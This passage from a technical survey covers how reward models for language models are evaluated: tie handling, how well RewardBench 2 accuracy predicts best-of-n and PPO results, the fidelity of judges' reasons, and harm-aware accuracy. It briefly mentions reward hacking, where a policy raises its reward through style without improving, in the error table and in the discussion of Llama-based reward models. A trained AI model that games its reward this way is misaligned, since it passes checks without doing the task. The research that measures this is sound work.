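The rule for scoring ties can determine which reward model looks best. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for video reward models, reports that VisionReward tied on 21% of pairs. It ranks seventh of nine if ties count as errors and second if they are excluded. Based on the average figures, its accuracy would be roughly 56% with ties as errors, 67% with half credit for each tie, and 71% with ties excluded. Excluding ties favors a model that abstains on difficult pairs, while counting them as errors rewards replacing every tie with a guess.

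### Accuracy that gives credit for ties

None of these rules rewards a model for recognizing that two answers are equally good. Researchers in machine translation met this problem when they tested automatic metrics, which score translations much as reward models score answers. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, found that human ratings tied on up to 53% of pairs, mostly because neither translation contained an error. They propose the measure

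$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{eq}}=\frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly}+\text{ties correctly predicted}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A metric with continuous scores almost never predicts an exact tie, so "Ties Matter" (Deutsch et al., 2023) adds a step called tie calibration. It treats any two scores less than $\varepsilon$ apart as tied and chooses the $\varepsilon$ that gives the highest accuracy.

Their example has six translations with human ratings of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. The table shows their two metrics, A and B, and a third metric, C, which ranks the translations exactly as B does.

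| Metric | Scores | Human ties left out | Ties counted | After tie calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 8 of 9 | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| C | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 4, 5 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

B looks perfect when ties are left out, although it gives different scores to four equally good translations. Tie calibration also distinguishes B from C, which ordinary accuracy cannot do because their rankings are the same. Tie-aware accuracy therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores but not on their overall scale, since multiplying all the scores by ten makes the best $\varepsilon$ ten times as large.

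On English-German translations, the ranking of 18 metrics changed considerably depending on how ties were treated. A judge based on GPT-4, which gave equal scores to 70% of pairs, came first under one traditional measure, fifteenth under another that counts its ties as errors, and sixth under tie-aware accuracy. But under tie-aware accuracy, the best metric scored only about 7 points higher than a useless one that called every pair a tie (60.5% versus 53.4%). Deutsch and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting separately how well a metric detects ties and how well it ranks the other pairs.

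The threshold may not carry over to new data either. A threshold chosen on the previous year's data worked almost as well as one chosen on the test data for English-German, but not for Chinese-English, perhaps because the share of ties there had risen from 23% to 41%. Thresholds also give inconsistent results. If gaps of up to 1 count as ties, scores of 1 and 2 tie, and so do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 do not.

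Applying this method to reward models would require human tie labels or groups of answers known to be equally good. Using a single $\varepsilon$ also assumes that the same reward gap means the same thing on every prompt, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee. The Ties subset avoids that assumption by comparing each prompt's gap between correct and wrong answers with the spread among its own correct answers.

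## How well accuracy predicts the trained model

A reward model benchmark is useful if models that score higher on it also lead to better answers in use. Malik and colleagues tested this for RewardBench 2 in best-of-n sampling and in reinforcement learning, and got very different results for the two.

### Best-of-16 results follow accuracy

Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model trained with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, generated 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answers it scored highest. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average test result of the answers it selected. Scores on the factuality questions were the best predictor overall, and scores on the mathematics questions predicted results in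 mathematics and coding especially well.

A strong link is expected because best-of-n uses only the ranking. The link also depends on a policy whose answers vary in quality. When the researchers sampled answers from stronger models, so many of the 16 were correct that the choice among them revealed little about the reward model.

### Seventeen runs with PPO

Malik and colleagues then trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models, using PPO and a KL coefficient of 0.05. They measured the average score on nine tests, which was 54.1 before training, and reported the best checkpoint for each reward model.

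| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, Tulu data included | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, with flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Two built on Tulu, other data only | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

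Accuracy made almost no difference among the first nine reward models. Their benchmark scores span 19 points, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which learned from the same preference data without a separate reward model, scored 60.3. The policies' scores may therefore level off at about 60 more because of limits in the data or the tests than because of the quality of the reward models. Reporting only the best checkpoint may also make the policies look more similar, because it hides any later decline.

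Accuracy mattered a great deal among the least accurate reward models. Guessing yields about 25% on most of the benchmark, so the reward model that scored 21.9 did no better than chance, and its policy did not improve. The model that scored 6.1 systematically preferred wrong answers, and its policy lost 16 points.

The correlation between accuracy and the PPO result depends heavily on which reward models are included. Over all 17 runs in the table, it is 0.72. Without the run at 6.1, it drops to 0.21. Without the three reward models trained on flipped labels, it is −0.72, because the most accurate remaining models did worst. Over the same 14 reward models, the correlation between accuracy and best-of-16 results is still 0.66.

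### Lineage and training prompts

The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, but they raised the policy's score by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Some of the 17 reward models differ in only one respect, so comparing them helps separate the possible causes. The next table shows the policy's score after PPO for reward models trained at the same learning rate for one pass through the data, excluding those with flipped labels. Skywork in the table is a second preference dataset.

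| Preference data | Built on Tulu 3 8B SFT | Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 59.5, 60.3 | 56.4 |
| Tulu and Skywork | 60.4 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Skywork | 58.5 | – |

Switching the reward model's base from Tulu to Llama Instruct lowered the trained model's score by 3 to 6 points, although it raised the reward model's RewardBench 2 score by 4 to 10. Leaving the Tulu data out of the reward model's training lowered the trained model's score by about 2 points. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu data, so reward models trained on Skywork alone scored answers to less familiar prompts. The Tulu data also includes some of the policy's own answers.

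It is less clear why the base matters so much. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct started from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. In a separate test, Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy to imitate Llama's style, which would raise the reward without improving test results. The researchers did not test this explanation.

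The size of the rewards could also contribute to the shortfall, because the same KL coefficient can be a strong constraint with one reward model and a weak one with another. Malik and colleagues do not report the reward variance or typical reward gaps for these 17 models. They repeated the runs with mismatched reward models at a lower coefficient of 0.0325, and the shortfall remained, which makes it less likely that the penalty was too strong for small reward gaps. Testing whether it was too weak for large gaps would require a higher coefficient.

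Malik and colleagues conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful reinforcement learning. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself. The runs support a minimum benchmark score between 42 and 50 in this setup, but all the evidence below that level comes from reward models trained on deliberately flipped labels. Razin and colleagues prove that, in theory, a reward model that ranks almost all answers wrongly can still train a policy quickly if it scores one good answer far above the rest. Flipped labels cause the opposite error because they teach the reward model to prefer bad answers.

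### Earlier studies and newer benchmarks

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones. The experiments tested relevance, factuality and completeness on QA-FEEDBACK, a question-answering dataset, and used separate, more accurate reward models to score the results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy, with large differences between policies whose reward models were about equally accurate. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also found only weak correlations for existing benchmarks.

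These results are compatible with the PPO runs. If every candidate reward model is accurate enough, which one trains the best policy will depend on other properties, and it may well not be the most accurate one. This doesn't mean that making a given reward model less accurate would improve it.

Some newer benchmarks are designed to predict training results directly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses performance on cheaper tasks to predict the results of full training, which is too expensive to run for every candidate reward model. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) suggests that poor calibration, which accuracy benchmarks can miss, may contribute to the weak correlations between accuracy and training results. It also cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations, which concentrate on a reward model's failures, predict the trained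 policy's performance better than average scores do.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. Ma and colleagues call accuracy on the benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. Its rank correlation was 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results, higher than for the two benchmarks they compared it with. But they tested only six reward models, and a random ordering of six would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Their narrow confidence intervals are for each reward model's accuracy, measured on about a thousand pairs per topic, and do not make the correlation more certain.

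### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align*, the study of judges that reason in writing, offers an explanation for failed training that does not involve the size of rewards. The accuracy of two of its judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The researchers used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's test results kept improving only with Qwen3-14B and got worse with RRM-32B.

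The researchers then examined the judges' explanations. In one example, a user describes freezing during a presentation. The better answer is sympathetic and the other is clinical. A judge picks the sympathetic answer but gives its bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained by this judge could learn to write more lists instead of becoming more sympathetic.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's explanation captured the same decisive reason. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reason are right. RRM-32B scores 30.6% and Qwen3-14B scores 44.5%, although their accuracies are nearly equal, at 74.7% and 74.1%.

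On HelpSteer3, accuracy had a correlation of 0.366 with the trained policies' average results, while the fidelity score had a correlation of 0.947. This contrast depends largely on one judge, RRM-32B. The published correlations are consistent with a set of seven judges, RRM-32B and six others whose policies' results the paper lists. The last two columns show the figures without RRM-32B.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Fidelity | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
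|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still predicts the results better, but accuracy also predicts them fairly well. Accuracy's overall correlation is weak mainly because it did not identify the one judge that went wrong. This result matters because developers would most like a benchmark to catch that kind of failure, but it rests on a single example.

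A training experiment provides better evidence. Researchers trained two versions of each of two judges on the same data, rewarding one version for every correct verdict and the other only when its reason was also right. The larger judge's two versions had accuracies of 75.5% and 76.3% on HelpSteer3, and the policies trained with them averaged 59.4 and 61.7. The smaller judge's versions had accuracies of 72.9% and 73.1%, and their policies averaged 57.6 and 59.7. For both judges, the two versions differed by less than 1 point in accuracy, but their policies' averages differed by more than 2 points.

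Gemini 3 Pro supplied explanations for both the judges' training data and the benchmark, so a high score for fidelity may partly reflect agreement with Gemini. The method also needs a written explanation to check, and an ordinary reward model does not provide one.

### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy counts every misranked pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* classifies errors by their effect on policy gradient training. For a tabular policy, each answer's logit changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. The logit therefore falls if the answer's reward is below the policy's average. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, the average reward never falls during training, so an answer that starts below average stays below average.

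Suppose the average reward is 0.2 and a poor answer is truly worth −0.3. Scoring it −0.9 does little harm, even if this ranks it below a worse answer, because training discourages both. A language model also uses the same parameters for every answer, so an answer with a low reward can still become more likely if it closely resembles one with a high reward.

| Error in the reward | Effect on training |
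|---|---|
| A poor answer gets the wrong score, but one that is still below average | Usually benign |
| An answer the policy almost never writes gets the wrong score | Benign for a limited time |
| A mediocre answer the policy often writes gets a low score | Can be beneficial |
| A poor answer gets a higher score than the best answer | Harmful, because it can cause reward hacking |
| A poor answer the policy often writes gets a middling score | Harmful, because training can stall there |

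### How a mediocre answer stalls training

The beneficial error is the least intuitive. In the paper's example, the ground-truth reward is 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre answer and −1 for all the others. The proxy reward differs only in giving the mediocre answer −1. The table works through the first update for a policy that writes three answers with the probabilities shown. As before, each gradient is the answer's probability times its advantage.

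| Answer | Probability | Ground truth: reward | Ground truth: gradient | Proxy: reward | Proxy: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 0.003 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.93 | 0.8 | 0.099 | −1 | −0.019 |
| Bad | 0.06 | −1 | −0.102 | −1 | −0.001 |

Under the ground truth, the best answer has the largest advantage, but the policy produces the mediocre answer 93 times as often. The mediocre answer's logit therefore rises 32 times as fast, and the best answer loses probability even though its logit is also rising. Under gradient flow, the best answer's probability falls from 1% to about 0.13% before it recovers, and it takes more than 4,000 units of time to reach 90%, compared with about 34 under the proxy.

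Training on the proxy makes the policy worse at first. As the policy moves away from the mediocre answer, it also produces the bad answer more often, so its average ground-truth reward drops from 0.69 to about 0.55 before rising. A developer who stopped training too early would conclude that the proxy was worse.

The paper proves a general version of this result. If the best answer is rare enough compared with the mediocre one, training on the ground truth takes longer to reach a high ground-truth reward than training on the proxy does, and the difference can be arbitrarily large. If $\pi_\star$ is the initial probability of the best answer, the training time is at least proportional to $\pi_\star^{-14/13}$ under the ground truth and at most proportional to $\pi_\star^{-1}$ under the proxy.

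The guaranteed ratio between the times grows very slowly because these two exponents are so close. Making the best answer 10,000 times rarer only doubles the guaranteed ratio. The actual ratio can grow much faster. In the three-answer example, making the best answer ten times rarer multiplies the training time by about a hundred under the ground truth and about ten under the proxy. The proof also has strict conditions. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, it requires the best answer to have an initial probability below about one in a million, and the bad answers to have a combined initial probability between 4% and 8%.

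The last error in the list swaps the two rewards, so the middle answer is really worth −1 but the reward model scores it 0.8. The policy can then get stuck on that bad answer, even though the best answer still has the highest score.

How similar the answers are also matters. The theorem assumes that raising one answer's logit leaves the others unchanged. If raising the mediocre answer's logit lowers the best answer's, the delay gets longer, and the policy may never reach the best answer. If the two are very similar, encouraging the mediocre answer also encourages the best one, so scoring the mediocre answer low could do harm. For example, a mathematical solution with one slip at the end may be a useful step towards a correct solution, so penalizing it heavily would be risky.

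### Partial credit

The same theory applies when developers decide whether to reward partly correct responses. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only if the response followed both.

When the policy initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, although there were exceptions in which it quickly learned both. Rewarding only full success could lead it to learn both, but this worked in only about half of the runs. In the rest, it learned neither, because it rarely wrote a fully correct answer to learn from. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

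### Harm-aware accuracy

The researchers used the classification to build a better accuracy measure. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answers $y^-_1,\dots,y^-_K$, ordinary accuracy requires $y^+$ to have the highest reward. Harm-aware accuracy counts the prompt as correct if

$$\max_k r(x,y^-_k)<\max\{r(x,y^+),\,\bar r(x)\},$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of answers sampled from the policy. A misranking no longer counts as an error if all the rejected answers score below that average.

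Suppose the policy's average reward is 0.5 and the preferred answer scores 0.1. If the rejected answer scores 0.3, the pair counts as an error under ordinary accuracy but not under the new measure. If it scores 0.8, the pair counts as an error under both. The new measure depends on the policy and on the gaps between rewards, because a strictly increasing transformation of the rewards can move an answer from one side of the average to the other.

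Harm-aware accuracy can also miss serious errors. If the preferred answer is the best one available and the reward model scores it below average, training will discourage it. The metric still counts the prompt as correct as long as the rejected answers also score below average.

The test used the runs described earlier, with 13 public reward models and four policies. The table below gives the published rank correlations between each measure and the gain in ground-truth reward. The last two columns show regret, the percentage of the best available gain that a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model.

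| Policy | Correlation: ordinary | Correlation: harm-aware | Regret: ordinary | Regret: harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly helped for the two Llama policies. For OLMo, it made little difference to the correlation and led to a worse choice of reward model. For the Qwen policy, it differed from ordinary accuracy by at most 0.004 for any reward model. That policy had not yet learned to follow instructions, so its average reward was probably too low for many errors to count as harmless.

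All the correlations were below 0.4, and they are imprecise because they are based on only 13 reward models. A correlation of 0.29 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.7. The zero regret for both Llama policies also comes from a single reward model, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which was the best for both and had the highest harm-aware accuracy.

The researchers also tried giving more weight to test answers that the policy was likely to write. This did not consistently help, which suggests that errors on unlikely answers were not the main reason for accuracy's weak correlations. The researchers also point out that a ranking contains only coarse information about the ground-truth reward, and that benchmarks often lack the prompts and answers that matter in training.

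The second limit is that the correlations became much worse, and turned negative, when accuracy was measured on RewardBench 2 prompts instead of the training prompts. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward, which badly damaged two of the four policies, ranked sixth of the 13 in accuracy on the training prompts but second to last on RewardBench 2, with 47%. A minimum score of 50% would have excluded it, but also RM-Gemma-2B, which came last with 39% yet produced the second-largest gain for two of the four policies.
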